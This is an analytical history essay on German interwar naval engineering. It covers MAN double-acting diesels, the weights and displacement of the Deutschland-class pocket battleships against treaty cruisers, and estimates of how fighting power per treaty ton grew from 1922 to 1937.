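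MAN agreed to build a six-cylinder engine of 12,000 horsepower for the centre shaft of the battleship Prinzregent Luitpold, starting with a three-cylinder version for tests. In January 1912 a broken lever let flame from a cylinder reach the air supply, where lubricating oil had collected. The explosion and fire killed ten people and badly injured fourteen. Prinzregent Luitpold went to war with an empty centre engine room. The six-cylinder engine passed its five-day acceptance test only in 1917, when the navy could not spare the ship for the months needed to install it.

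In 1926 MAN's engineer Gustav Pielstick began a new series of double-acting engines that were smaller and ran much faster. The Deutschland's engines produced nearly three times as much power per litre as the battleship engine because they turned at 450 revolutions a minute instead of about 135. Brandes credits the lower weight to the higher speed and the design of the individual parts. He does not mention the aluminium and magnesium alloys that an American engineer suspected in 1929.

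The navy tried out the new type of engine in two other ships. The light cruiser Leipzig had four diesel engines of 3,100 horsepower on its centre shaft for cruising, and steam turbines on the outer two. The gunnery training ship Bremse ran entirely on diesels, with eight engines of about 3,400 horsepower. The navy signed the contract for Leipzig's engines in March 1928 and, without waiting for the results, ordered the Deutschland's that October, about three years before Leipzig was finished.

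Pearce writes that MAN welded the frames of the whole series from steel plate, to make them stiff and lighter than castings. But Brandes remembered that Leipzig and Bremse still had cast frames. He thought MAN changed to welding after a speed governor failed in Bremse and an engine ran out of control and collapsed. If he was right, the trial ships affected how MAN built later engines, though they came too late to affect the decision to use diesels.

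### How heavy was the machinery?

The press made the engines sound very light. *Naval Warfare* (1930), a report in the Auckland Star, quoted the British naval correspondent H. C. Bywater as saying that they weighed less than 18 pounds per horsepower, compared with 150 for the lightest diesel machinery in earlier motor ships. An American engineer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1929 had heard a figure of 17 pounds.

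Those figures look more like the navy's target than the weight of the finished engines. Brandes states that when development began in 1927 and 1928, the aim was 6 to 8 kilograms (13.2 to 17.6 pounds) per horsepower. Pearce gives the weight of a Deutschland engine as about 100 tonnes, which works out at 14 kilograms (31 pounds) per horsepower. The press figure is even harder to believe because a later MAN engine, with cylinders of the same size in a more compact V arrangement, still weighed 8.75 kilograms (19 pounds) per horsepower when MAN tested it during the Second World War.

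Even at 31 pounds per horsepower, the engines weighed half as much as ordinary merchant-ship engines, which Brandes puts at 28 kilograms, or 62 pounds. However, a ship also needs gears, shafts, propellers, pumps and pipes. The American engineer assumed that the complete plant would weigh twice as much as the engines, or 34 pounds per horsepower, and noted that American cruisers' steam machinery weighed about the same. He had started from the 17-pound figure, so his estimate was almost certainly too low.

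Adding auxiliary diesels, gears and shafting to the 100-tonne engine gives a rough total of 46 pounds per horsepower, excluding pipes, exhaust ducts and smaller equipment. The auxiliary diesels drove the blowers and pumps. If they needed about a fifth of the main engines' power and weighed as much per horsepower, they added 6 pounds to this total. Gears and shafting like those of a British cruiser would have added another 8 or 9. The table applies the 46-pound rate and the other rates to the Deutschland's 56,800 horsepower.

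| Machinery | Pounds per horsepower | Tons for 56,800 horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines alone, press figures | 17–18 | 430–455 |
| Diesel engines alone, at 100 tonnes each | 31 | 790 |
| Complete diesel plant, American estimate of 1929 | 34 | 860 |
| Complete diesel plant, from 100-tonne engines | at least 46 | at least 1,170 |
| Complete steam plant, American cruisers | 34 | 860 |
| Complete steam plant, British cruisers of 1928 | 46 | 1,170 |

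On these figures, the diesel plant weighed at least as much as a British steam plant of the same power and about 300 tons more than an American one. The comparison is uncertain because the 100 tonnes may include equipment that belongs under another heading, but it agrees with NavWeaps, which states that German diesels delivered substantially less power than steam for the same weight. The American engineer also believed that steam had more room to improve. He thought high pressure, welding and light alloys could reduce a 100,000-horsepower steam plant to 20 or 25 pounds per horsepower.

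The Deutschland's machinery was light mainly because the ship had little power. The American engineer calculated that halving the power of a 10,000-ton cruiser had saved 1,000 tons. At his rate of 34 pounds per horsepower, the difference in power between the Deutschland and the 107,000-horsepower Pensacola accounts for about 760 tons. Either way, the saving came from accepting a speed of 26 knots, and a steam ship of the same power would have saved just as much.

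### Fuel and range

The MAN engines used 180 to 195 grams (0.40 to 0.43 pounds) of oil per horsepower-hour, including the oil for the blowers and pumps. The American engineer had expected 0.45 pounds, compared with 0.8 for the steam cruisers his country was building and 0.6 for the best steam plant he thought possible. The British destroyer Acheron roughly matched the 0.6 figure.

A diesel needs less fuel than a steam turbine for the same power because it burns the fuel inside the cylinder, where the gas can be far hotter than a turbine's steam, and because it has no condenser carrying heat away into the sea. A pound of fuel oil releases about 19,000 British thermal units. At 0.42 pounds per horsepower-hour, the diesel turned about a third of that heat into work, while a steam cruiser using 0.8 pounds turned about a sixth.

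Bywater reported that the ship could travel 10,000 miles at 20 knots without refuelling, while the newest British cruisers could travel 10,400 miles only at 13 knots. This range is more plausible than the engine weight he reported. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so if this ship needed 56,800 horsepower for 26 knots, it needed about 26,000 for 20 knots. Travelling 10,000 miles at 20 knots takes 500 hours. The diesels would have burned about 2,400 tons of oil in that time. A steam plant using 0.8 pounds per horsepower-hour would have burned about 4,600 tons, nearly half the ship's nominal displacement.

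Fuel savings on this scale soon outweighed any extra weight in the engine room. If a diesel plant weighed 12 pounds per horsepower more than an American steam plant but burned 0.38 pounds less oil per horsepower each hour, the fuel saved would have made up the difference after about 32 hours at full power, or some 800 miles. But treaty tonnage excluded fuel, so the diesel ship still counted as heavier.

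The ships also performed well on long voyages. In early 1935 the Deutschland covered 12,286 nautical miles in 32 days, at an average of 16 knots, and its captain reported that 20 days in the tropics had not affected the engines. According to Weapons and Warfare, Konteradmiral Fuchs, who later oversaw military requirements for new ships, thought range figures understated the diesels' advantage. A diesel ship could drift with its engines off and reach full speed almost at once, while a steamship had to keep burning fuel to stay ready because cold turbines needed two hours to reach full power.

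### Vibration and breakdowns

MAN and the navy had saved weight everywhere, including on the engine foundations, and this caused severe vibration. A research institute measured it at the navy's request from 1931 to 1934. At some speeds nobody could use the rangefinders, so the guns' long range was of little use. The sights for guns, torpedoes and searchlights sometimes shook so much that no image was visible.

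The shaking also split welded seams and the corners of the engine foundations soon after the ships entered service, and the cracks spread so fast that crews had to limit engine speed. Brandes traces cracks in the Deutschland to the five-cylinder auxiliary engines, which tended to rock from end to end because their moving parts did not balance one another. The navy greatly strengthened the foundations and fitted rotating weights that cancelled the rocking. In the second ship, Admiral Scheer, it hung the fire-control post on the mast from an independent suspension, which removed 90 per cent of the vibration there.

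The engines broke down often at first. Pistons came loose from their rods, a crankshaft broke in Leipzig, and sea-water cooling corroded the cylinders. Brandes admits that the designers had slightly exceeded safe stresses, at a time when nobody knew the limit. MAN later reduced the stress in one part of the crosshead by almost half, changed to a steel that resisted fatigue better, and fitted springs that damped the twisting of the crankshafts. Brandes insists that strengthening the moving parts added very little weight. If so, most of the trouble came from inexperience and could have been avoided without making the engines much heavier.

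By the outbreak of war the engines were reliable. In 1940 Grand Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, wrote to thank MAN, saying that the engines of the third ship, the Admiral Graf Spee, had met every demand throughout its South Atlantic operation. One of the ship's officers recalled that in the Battle of the River Plate, after four months at sea and with a badly fouled hull, it ran half a knot faster than its designed speed. Raeder's letter is weak evidence because he was thanking a supplier, but the contrast with the navy's trouble-prone high-pressure steam plants supports his account.

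Foreign engineers did not rush to copy the German diesels. Brandes recalled a British officer who thought they were at least 15 years ahead, but Rosen (1947), in *German Diesel-Engine Development*, drew on the files of an American naval mission and found nothing worth applying immediately to American engines. MAN offered double-acting engines again in the 1950s, but simpler types that needed less maintenance soon replaced them.

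### Back to steam, then back to diesel

In November 1933 Raeder asked his departments to compare diesels and steam turbines for future ships, and the summary of their answers favoured turbines on military grounds. Early faults in Bremse and Deutschland had strengthened the supporters of steam, who could also point to the promise of new high-pressure boilers. The navy chose steam for the fast battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, and later for Bismarck and Tirpitz.

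Power was probably the harder problem for the diesel's supporters. A ship of 150,000 horsepower would have needed 21 engines of the Deutschland's type. After the war, Raeder described the return to steam as a temporary measure until a suitable diesel became available. That explanation seems too simple, because the navy had severely cut MAN's funding for large diesels in about 1933. Fuchs called the return to steam a tragedy because it left the heavy ships without the range to operate in distant oceans.

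In 1938 the German navy again favored diesels. MAN developed a 12,500-horsepower engine for the planned H-class battleships, each of which was to have twelve. The engines alone weighed 225 tonnes each, or about 40 pounds per horsepower, compared with 37 pounds for the steam engines and boilers of a modern British battleship. The navy must therefore have wanted diesels for their range and readiness, and accepted the extra weight. It cancelled the ships after war broke out, and MAN completed only one test engine.

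MAN eventually built a large diesel that was clearly lighter for its power than steam machinery. Its V-shaped engine for destroyers, designed in 1940, weighed 51 tonnes and produced 10,000 horsepower, or 11 pounds per horsepower. British destroyers' steam engines and boilers still weighed about 24 pounds per horsepower in 1949. The German navy installed the new diesels in one destroyer, Z 51, but an Allied attack sank the ship in March 1945 before it was finished.

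## How did the Deutschland class carry 11-inch guns on a nominal 10,000 tons?

The designers of the Deutschland class offset the weight of 11-inch guns mainly by accepting a low speed. The ships' machinery had about half the power of a fast American cruiser's, which saved roughly as much weight as the larger guns added. Welding saved several hundred tons more. Even so, all three ships exceeded 10,000 tons, the first by at least 600 tons and the last by more than 2,000.

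### A replacement for old battleships

The class consisted of the Deutschland (commissioned in April 1933), the Admiral Scheer (November 1934) and the Admiral Graf Spee (January 1936). Each ship had six 11-inch guns in two triple turrets, eight 5.9-inch guns, and eight diesel engines driving two propellers. The German navy called them Panzerschiffe, or armoured ships, while the British called them pocket battleships.

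Versailles let Germany keep six old battleships and replace each of them, twenty years after its launch, with an armoured ship of no more than 10,000 tons. The Allies expected small coast-defence ships like those of the Scandinavian navies, but the treaty's naval clauses, as published by the U.S. State Department, set no limit on the replacements' gun calibre. However, Papers Past's *Succeeds Preussen*, a newspaper article of December 1931, states that Versailles capped the guns at 11 inches, and Navypedia's *Deutschland heavy cruisers* also traces the calibre to the treaty. The idea may have come from the old battleships' 11-inch guns.

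Article 192 still let the Allies decide what arms and ammunition German warships could have, and their control commission had refused to let the navy put 7.5-inch guns on its new light cruisers.

German designers began studying replacements in 1920 and soon saw that they could not combine heavy guns, thick armour and high speed on 10,000 tons. Early sketches included a 32-knot cruiser with eight 8-inch guns and a heavily armoured 22-knot ship with four 15-inch guns. Three designs from 1925 had six 12-inch guns and varying amounts of armour. The navy settled on 11-inch guns partly to avoid provoking the Allies. After its 1926 manoeuvres it also wanted more speed, and it finished the design in 1928. When the Allies learned the details, Germany offered to give up the ship in return for a place in the Washington system, but France refused.

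### Beside a treaty cruiser

The American cruiser Pensacola, completed in 1930, makes a useful comparison because the U.S. Navy built it to the same nominal 10,000 tons.

| | Deutschland | Pensacola |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Six 11-inch | Ten 8-inch |
| Weight of one salvo from the main guns | 3,960 lb | 2,600 lb |
| Armour belt | 2 to 3.1 in | 2.5 to 4 in |
| Power | 56,800 hp | 107,000 hp |
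| Speed | 26 knots designed, 28 on trial | 32.5 knots |
| Range | 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots | About 10,000 miles at 13 knots (press figure for cruisers of this type) |
| True standard displacement | 10,600 to 11,700 tons | About 9,100 tons |

The German salvo was 52 per cent heavier, but the German ship was also 16 to 29 per cent heavier, so the advantage per ton of real displacement was 18 to 31 per cent. Salvo weight also does not account for rate of fire, and 8-inch guns could fire faster than 11-inch ones.

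Published broadside figures for the class vary because they include different guns. Navypedia's figure of 2,164 kilograms (about 4,770 pounds) includes all six main guns and all eight 5.9-inch guns. Only four of the 5.9-inch guns were on each side of the ship, so it could fire at most about 4,370 pounds at one target at once.

The Deutschland class could hit harder than the Pensacola, but its side armour gave it no clear advantage because its belt was no thicker.

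### How much weight did engineering save?

According to Brown, about 90 per cent of the structure was welded, and reference works usually put the weight saved by welding at 15 per cent of the hull. People at the time preferred to give the saving in tons, and their estimates varied widely.

The highest claims for weight saved came from the least reliable sources. Papers Past's *New Battleship*, a newspaper report on the launch in May 1931, credited welding with saving 1,000 tons and light metals in the armament with saving another 550. In *Advantages of Welded Construction*, a letter to a motor trade journal during the Second World War, Brett also claimed that welding saved up to 1,000 tons, but he was managing director of a welding firm.

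| What saved the weight | Tons | Claimed by |
|---|---|---|
| Welding and special alloys together | 550 | *Succeeds Preussen*, 1931 |
| Welding in hull and machinery | 800 | U.S. Naval Institute, 1929 |
| Welding alone | 1,000 | *New Battleship*, 1931 |
| Light metals in the armament | 550 | *New Battleship*, 1931 |
| Welding alone | Up to 1,000 | Brett |

The percentages give a way to check these claims. If the welded hull weighed H tons, and welding had removed a share r of what a riveted hull would have weighed, then

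saving = rH / (1 − r)

The riveted hulls of Japan's Sendai-class cruisers made up about 38 per cent of their displacement. If the Deutschland's welded hull made up the same share of the ship's 10,600 tons, it weighed about 4,000 tons, and a 15 per cent saving comes to about 700 tons. At the 10 per cent that the Royal Navy found in its minesweeper Seagull, the saving would be about 440 tons. In 1931 the navy yard at Wilhelmshaven, which built the second and third ships, reported savings of up to 12 per cent, which would be about 550 tons.

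A saving of 1,000 tons from welding is hard to believe. If welding cut hull weight by 15 per cent, a riveted hull would have to weigh nearly 6,700 tons and the welded one nearly 5,700, more than half the ship's displacement. Even if the welded hull made up 45 per cent of the displacement, the saving would be only about 840 tons.

The launch report also describes the Deutschland as a 9,000-ton ship of 30,000 horsepower that floated in ten feet of water, but the real draught was 19 feet at standard displacement. Its claim that light metals saved 550 tons is just as doubtful, since aluminium would have had to replace roughly 860 tons of steel, and most of a gun turret's weight is in parts that must be very strong. The other newspaper article gave 550 tons as the combined saving from welding and alloys, so one of the two correspondents had probably misunderstood the figure.

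Riveted battleships had been firing larger guns for years, so Brett cannot be right that the shock of firing the 11-inch guns would have sheared the rivets of an ordinary hull. In the Deutschland, vibration from the engines burst the welded seams.

The American engineer who wrote about the design for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1929 is a more reliable source, but his 800 tons was an estimate of what welding could save in any 10,000-ton vessel, including savings on machinery, where welded parts could replace heavy castings. He wrote before the ship was built, and he doubted press reports that the hull was entirely welded. A hull saving of 450 to 700 tons fits the measured savings best.

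It is unclear how much the Germans gained from the stronger steel and more careful design that he estimated would save another 500 to 600 tons.

The diesel engines probably saved no weight compared with steam. Hansard (1932) records the Admiralty's reply in Parliament that a German publication had put the complete installation at about 49 pounds per horsepower, which was heavier than steam machinery for a similar ship. At 56,800 horsepower, that is about 1,240 tons. Sir Frederick Hall had asked whether machinery like the Deutschland's could weigh as little as 440 tons and so save more than 1,500 tons in a 10,000-ton ship. His 440 tons matches the press figure of 17 or 18 pounds per horsepower, which covers only the engines.

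The Admiralty had an interest in defending steam, which its spokesman had called more reliable and better suited to hard wear in large warships (Hansard, 1931). But the 49-pound figure came from Germany and agrees well with the estimate of at least 46 pounds based on the weight of a single engine.

Hall's figure of 1,500 tons makes more sense if he was comparing the ship with one that had merchant-ship engines. He had earlier asked about diesels weighing 120 pounds per horsepower. A plant of that kind would have weighed about 3,040 tons, 1,800 more than the real one. No navy would have put such engines in a cruiser, so this saving does not explain how the ship could carry 11-inch guns.

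### What did the designers give up?

The Deutschland's low power saved about 760 tons, based on the machinery weights of American cruisers, or 1,000 tons by the American engineer's estimate. On the lower figure, the diesels cancelled half the saving, because at 49 pounds per horsepower they weighed about 380 tons more than an American steam plant of the same power. The Deutschland's machinery was therefore only about 380 tons lighter than the Pensacola's, whereas a steam plant could have saved the full 760.

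For comparison, the engineer estimated that the German battery weighed at most 50 per cent more than an American cruiser's. If the cruiser's battery weighed about 1,000 tons, the German one added at most 500. A navy that accepted 26 knots could therefore have put six 11-inch guns on a riveted, steam-driven ship of about 10,000 tons. The engineer was right that there was nothing magical in the design.

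Armour was the other large sacrifice by battleship standards. A battleship's belt was usually thick enough to resist shells like those it fired, which for 11-inch guns meant about ten inches. The Deutschland's belt was 3.1 inches at its thickest. If it was about 350 feet long and 12 feet deep, each extra inch would have added about 150 tons for the two sides of the ship. A ten-inch belt would then have added over 1,000 tons, more than welding could have saved, even without heavier armour for the deck or turrets.

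The deck was also weak. In the first two ships, the armoured deck did not span the full width of the hull because of its weight. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Deutschland had no weight to spare for a thicker deck after Spanish Republican aircraft bombed it in 1937.

The designers kept some features that a raider could do without. Weapons and Warfare calls the ships over-armed for their size and says that even the 5.9-inch guns belonged on a battleship. Guns that could fire at both ships and aircraft would have saved weight by replacing two separate batteries, but Germany had no satisfactory gun of that kind at the time.

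### How far over the limit were the ships?

Germany declared each ship at 10,000 tons. The usual reference figures for standard displacement are higher, and they rise with each ship:

| Ship | Standard displacement (long tons) | Excess over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | 10,600 | 600 (6%) |
| Admiral Scheer | 11,550 | 1,550 (16%) |
| Admiral Graf Spee | 12,340 | 2,340 (23%) |

Other sources put the Deutschland well above 10,600 tons. Rico, in *Panzerschiff Deutschland*, gives 11,900 metric tons, or about 11,700 long tons. Brown gives the same figure for the class as a whole, 1,700 tons over the nominal 10,000. For the Graf Spee, Navypedia lists 12,100 tons, while NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* says the ship probably displaced 14,000.

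Some of the disagreement comes from mixing metric and long tons. Navypedia puts the three ships 17 to 25 per cent over the limit, although the displacements it lists give only 6 to 21 per cent. The 17 per cent matches Rico's figure for the Deutschland after conversion to long tons. The 25 per cent would result from converting the Graf Spee's 12,340 long tons to 12,540 metric tons and comparing that with a limit in long tons.

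Fuel probably accounts for the highest displacement figures. The Graf Spee displaced about 16,000 tons with full tanks, so 14,000 tons could be its weight at sea with some fuel burned. The ships also became heavier over time. The Deutschland had no aircraft catapult until the winter of 1935–36, and its crew grew from 619 in the design to more than 950.

The loading figures give a rough check on the Deutschland's standard displacement. A diesel ship has hardly any boiler water to leave out, so its standard displacement should be close to its full-load displacement minus its fuel. The Deutschland displaced 14,290 tons fully loaded and could hold about 2,710 tons of oil, which leaves about 11,580. If the 14,290 tons were metric, as Rico reports, the result is about 11,360 long tons. Either figure is closer to 11,700 than to 10,600. The full load may include lubricating oil and extra stores that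 standard displacement left out, so the check is not conclusive, but it suggests that the usual figure for the Deutschland is too low.

Even on that low figure, the excess of 600 tons was about as large as the whole saving from welding. On Rico's figure it was more than twice as large, and for the Graf Spee it was three to five times as large. If the German engineers had saved all the weight that the boldest press reports claimed, they should not have needed so much more. Either the savings were smaller, or the designers added several times as much weight as they had saved.

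Part of the argument about the breach depends on the meaning of "ton" in the Versailles treaty, which did not define it. The Washington treaty defined the term three years later, but it did not amend Versailles, and Germany did not sign it. Before 1922 each navy measured tonnage in its own way. Hansard (1929) records a parliamentary answer from March 1929 that older British ships kept their former ratings for this reason. The questioner assumed that the new method would make them look considerably smaller.

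A British member of Parliament asked the Admiralty what 10,000 tons of standard displacement would come to for the German ships by the method in force in 1919. According to Hansard (1929), the Admiralty could not say, because Germany had not published how much fuel the ships would carry. If the older method counted half the Deutschland's fuel, for example, the ship's displacement would have been about 1,350 tons higher, and the breach would have been much worse.

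It is unclear which definition of 10,000 tons the German designers used. The British question and the newspapers took the declared figure to be standard displacement, the most generous reading for Germany, and the ships still exceeded the limit. The choice between long and metric tons matters much less, because 10,000 metric tons is only about 160 long tons less than 10,000 long tons.

Foreign governments could not easily check the ships' tonnage. In February 1929 the Admiralty told the House of Commons that it knew only the description published in the press, and the minister saw nothing in that description that broke the treaty (Hansard, 1929).

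According to Weapons and Warfare, Germany argued that any excess weight had gone into protection, not hitting power. This is partly true, since all three ships had the same main guns, and the Graf Spee had a belt four inches thick, compared with 3.1 inches at most in the Deutschland. Its armoured deck also reached the full width of the hull. But with the dimensions assumed above, the thicker belt would have added only about 200 tons, while the Graf Spee was 1,740 tons heavier by the usual figures. It also had a wider hull, a catapult, more electrical power and better anti-aircraft guns.

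The defence would be weak even if every extra ton had been armour, because a ship kept within 10,000 tons would have had to give up guns, speed or something else to carry it.

### The price

*Succeeds Preussen* put the cost of the first ship at £4 million or more, about double the cost of a modern cruiser of the same displacement. That is £400 per declared ton, or about £340 per ton if the Deutschland really displaced 11,700. *New Ships* (Southland Times, January 1935) reported a British correspondent's estimate that the wider German programme of five pocket battleships and five cruisers would cost £31 million, double the British cost per ton. If the battleships were 10,000 tons each and the cruisers 6,000, this comes to nearly £390 a ton. The two estimates agree, but the second is weaker than it appears because the fourth and fifth ships became much larger battleships.

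The correspondent blamed electric welding and special light materials for the high cost. The materials may well have been expensive, but in British yards welding cost nearly the same as riveting. German warships seem to have been expensive in general. According to another newspaper report in Papers Past, Germany's 6,000-ton cruisers cost far more than British ships of 10,000 tons. Britain's devaluation of the pound in 1931 also made German prices look higher in sterling.

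The American engineer expected one Ersatz Preussen, the German navy's name for the first ship before its launch, to cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser built in Germany. He asked whether the American or British navy would rather have one such ship or two ordinary treaty cruisers. Both navies already had battleships with much heavier guns, and he thought they could get more for their money from a cheaper design.

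The Treaty of Versailles limited how many ships Germany could have and how large they could be, but not what it could spend on them. Paying double for a stronger ship made sense if the treaty ruled out buying a second one. The German public was harder to convince, and the Social Democrats campaigned in the 1928 election with a slogan calling for food instead of armoured cruisers.

### The River Plate

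In 1929 a member of Parliament asked which class of British warship could take on the new German ship alone. The First Lord of the Admiralty declined to say, because the conditions in which ships met varied too much (Hansard, 1929). The launch report of 1931, however, claimed that the Deutschland's guns could destroy two modern cruisers before they got within range to fire back.

On 13 December 1939 the Graf Spee met three British cruisers off the River Plate in South America. Exeter had six 8-inch guns, while Ajax and Achilles had eight 6-inch guns each. Together the three displaced about 22,400 tons, nearly twice as much as the German ship. Yet one salvo from the Graf Spee's main guns weighed about 3,960 pounds, compared with about 3,330 for those of the three cruisers combined.

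The Graf Spee's 11-inch guns put all of the 8-inch cruiser Exeter's turrets out of action and forced it to withdraw, as their designers had hoped. They also damaged Ajax, but they did not keep the cruisers out of range. The British ships were faster and attacked from different directions, so the Graf Spee had to divide its fire or leave some of them unengaged. The British 6-inch guns also fired much faster than its 11-inch guns.

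The thin armour also mattered. By most accounts, one of Exeter's 8-inch shells penetrated the Graf Spee and wrecked the equipment that cleaned its diesel fuel. The ship could not outrun Ajax and Achilles, which followed it to Montevideo. Its captain, Hans Langsdorff, believed false reports that a much stronger British force had arrived and scuttled the ship on 17 December.

The Graf Spee's battle contradicted the claim that such a ship could destroy two cruisers before they reached it. It is otherwise weak evidence about the design, because it was a single battle and its outcome depended partly on one captain's decisions. The Graf Spee was also the heaviest of the three ships, so the battle did not show what a 10,000-ton version could have done. Weapons and Warfare suggests that Germany might have done better with fast, well-armoured, diesel-powered light cruisers.

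## How fast did fighting power per treaty ton rise?

Lighter hulls and machinery probably raised fighting power per treaty ton by between 1 and 2 per cent a year from 1922 to 1937. That estimate covers only weight savings. Guns, shells and aiming equipment also improved with little added weight, and some navies built ships that were heavier than they admitted.

Fighting power has no single scale, so the answer depends on how it is measured. A designer who saved 500 tons on a 10,000-ton cruiser could use them for thicker armour, more guns or more powerful engines. Thicker armour would help the ship survive a gun battle with another cruiser but would not help it catch a faster one, and there was no agreed way to compare a knot of speed with an inch of armour. Equivalent tonnage avoids this problem by estimating how large a ship with the same features would have been if built with the methods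 of 1922.

### What the possible savings were worth

The American engineer who wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1929 gave the most useful figures for a 10,000-ton ship: 800 tons from welding, and 500 to 600 from stronger steel and more careful design. Taking the middle of the second range, the total is

800 + 550 = 1,350 tons

With the multiplier of two to four from 1937, a ship built without the new methods would have been larger by

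1,350 × 2 = 2,700 tons, or 1,350 × 4 = 5,400 tons

Its equivalent tonnage is then 12,700 to 15,400 tons. Over the 15 years from 1922 to 1937, this works out at an annual growth of

(12,700 / 10,000)^(1/15) − 1 = 1.6 per cent

(15,400 / 10,000)^(1/15) − 1 = 2.9 per cent

These savings were estimates of what was possible, not of what any navy had achieved. The engineer wrote that almost no finished ship represented the most its designers could achieve, because they had to satisfy too many conflicting requirements. The annual rate also depends on the period chosen. He thought the methods were already available in 1929, and if the same savings had taken only seven years, the rate would have been 3.5 to 6.4 per cent a year. But no navy had built such a ship by 1929, and yards spent much of the 1930s learning to weld large hulls.

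Navies probably achieved only about half of what he thought possible. Welding and high-tensile steel were hard to combine, and even the largely welded Deutschland probably saved only 450 to 700 tons of hull weight. Most cruisers had much less welding.

According to Sims and colleagues, the designers of the US Navy's Brooklyn-class light cruisers of the mid-1930s expected lengthwise framing and wider use of high-grade steel to free 280 tons for armour. This is about half of the 500 to 600 tons that the engineer had hoped to save with stronger steel and better design.

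Some of the Brooklyn's weight savings came from compromises rather than better engineering. Its designers became too optimistic about the ship's weight, and to stay under 10,000 tons they had to leave out the forward part of the armour belt and accept higher stresses in the hull. The fleet lost some confidence in the design after one ship of the class, the Savannah, ran over its own anchor chain in a gale and the chain sliced through the bow.

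The 1929 figures also leave out most of the improvement in engines and boilers. Kingcome's weights for British cruiser machinery fell from 47 pounds per shaft horsepower just after the First World War to 30 in 1949, about 1.4 per cent a year. At that rate, an 80,000-horsepower plant would have become about 330 tons lighter in 15 years. Adding this to half of the engineer's savings gives roughly 1,000 tons.

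| Assumption | Weight saved (tons) | Equivalent tonnage, multiplier of 2 | Equivalent tonnage, multiplier of 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the savings of 1929 | 1,350 | 12,700 | 15,400 | 1.6–2.9% |
| Half of them | 675 | 11,350 | 12,700 | 0.8–1.6% |
| Half of them, plus lighter machinery | 1,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 1.2–2.3% |

The last row is the most realistic, although it combines an American estimate for hulls with British results for machinery and may count some welded machinery parts twice.

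For cruisers, the lower multiplier is also more likely than the higher one. A multiplier of 4 requires three-quarters of a ship's weight to grow in step with its size. In the cruisers with available figures, hull and machinery together made up roughly 54 to 60 per cent of the ship's weight, which gives a multiplier of 2.2 to 2.5. With that multiplier and 1,000 tons saved, the rate is 1.3 to 1.5 per cent a year.

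The same engineering would have produced a much larger gain if only guns and armour counted. An early treaty cruiser with 1,000 tons of guns and ammunition and about 420 tons of armour, like the French Duquesne, had a military load of 14 per cent of 10,000 tons. Putting another 675 tons into guns and armour would raise that share to 21 per cent, and putting in the full 1,350 tons would raise it to 28 per cent. Over 15 years, military load per ton would grow by 2.6 to 4.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.8 to 2.9 per cent for equivalent tonnage. The growth rate is higher because military load started as a small part of the ship.

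### Early and late cruisers

Finished ships should provide a check on these estimates. The table compares the Pensacola, one of the first two American treaty cruisers, with the Wichita, the last American heavy cruiser of the treaty period. It also compares Britain's Kent, an early treaty cruiser, with the Southampton of the late 1930s.

| | Pensacola (1930) | Wichita (1939) | Kent (1928) | Southampton (1937) |
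|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement (tons) | 9,100 | 10,589 | 9,750 | 9,100 |
| Main guns | Ten 8-inch | Nine 8-inch | Eight 8-inch | Twelve 6-inch |
| Armour belt | 2.5 to 4 in | 4 to 6 in | 1 in | 4.5 in |
| Shaft horsepower | 107,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| Speed (knots) | 32.5 | 33 | 31.5 | 32 |

American cruisers' main guns per thousand tons fell by 23 per cent, from 1.10 in the Pensacola to 0.85 in the Wichita, but their protection improved greatly. History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* reports that later calculations showed an 8-inch shell could pierce the Pensacola's belt at up to 24,000 yards. At 16,000 yards, one could pierce the deck over the magazines, since shells fall more steeply at long range. The ship was therefore vulnerable at every practical range to a cruiser with similar guns. An enemy had to come within 10,000 yards to pierce the Wichita's belt,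 according to the encyclopedia article *USS Wichita (CA 45)*.

The Wichita's designers could have added this armour without any better engineering, because the ship was 1,489 tons heavier than the Pensacola. Of that difference, 900 tons was treaty allowance that the Pensacola had not used. The other 589 tons put the Wichita over the limit, by Navypedia's figure for its displacement. (Sims and colleagues write that the United States stayed strictly within the limits, which was not quite true of this ship.)

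By a rough calculation, the thicker belt and deck account for some 800 tons, or just over half of the extra displacement. If the protected part of each ship was about 350 feet long and 60 feet wide, thickening the deck from one inch to two and a quarter added about 480 tons, and making a belt 12 feet deep about two inches thicker on each side added another 300. Heavier turret armour would have added more. The Wichita had one turret fewer than the Pensacola, and its lower power saved about 100 tons, at 34 pounds per horsepower.

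Besides more armour, the Wichita had a longer hull than the Pensacola, higher sides and twice as many 5-inch guns. Better engineering may have helped to offset the weight of these features, but comparing the two ships cannot show by how much. The expected saving of 280 tons in the Brooklyn class, whose hull design the Wichita shared, is a better guide. With a multiplier of 2 to 4, it adds 5.6 to 11.2 per cent to the equivalent tonnage of a 10,000-ton ship. If that took about eight years of design work, the rate was 0.7 to 1.3 per cent a year, which agrees well with the assumption that navies achieved half of the savings of 1929.

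Official figures for the cruisers built between the Pensacola and the Wichita confirm that unused tonnage distorts the comparison. The Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U. S. Naval Vessels* (1938) lists the first eight American treaty cruisers at standard displacements of 9,050 to 9,300 tons, which together left 7,100 tons of the limit unused. The New Orleans, completed in 1934, reached 9,950 tons.

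*Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an undated press report on the later ships, claimed that the first eight could have been as well protected as the last ten if their designers had known how light the ships would turn out. This may be an exaggeration, but it supports the view that much of the improvement in armour came from using the whole treaty allowance.

In another pair of American ships, some of the apparent weight saving came from a smaller and slower design rather than from technical progress. The Quincy, completed in 1936, had the same main and anti-aircraft guns as the New Orleans but displaced 9,375 tons, or 575 fewer, a reduction of nearly 6 per cent in about two years. Its hull was also five feet shorter at the waterline, and its designed speed was 0.7 knots lower.

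The British pair is even harder to interpret. The Southampton displaced 650 tons less than the Kent, yet its belt was 3.5 inches thicker, which would have added about 500 tons at the dimensions assumed for the Wichita. However, its twelve guns fired about 1,340 pounds of shells in one salvo, compared with about 2,050 for the Kent's eight. Per ton of displacement, the Southampton's salvo was 30 per cent lighter. Its 6-inch guns fired faster, which made up for some of the difference, but each shell was much less able to pierce armour.

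Britain had also given up range. According to Navypedia, the Kent could carry 3,200 to 3,400 tons of oil. The Southampton carried about 2,000, which allowed a smaller hull.

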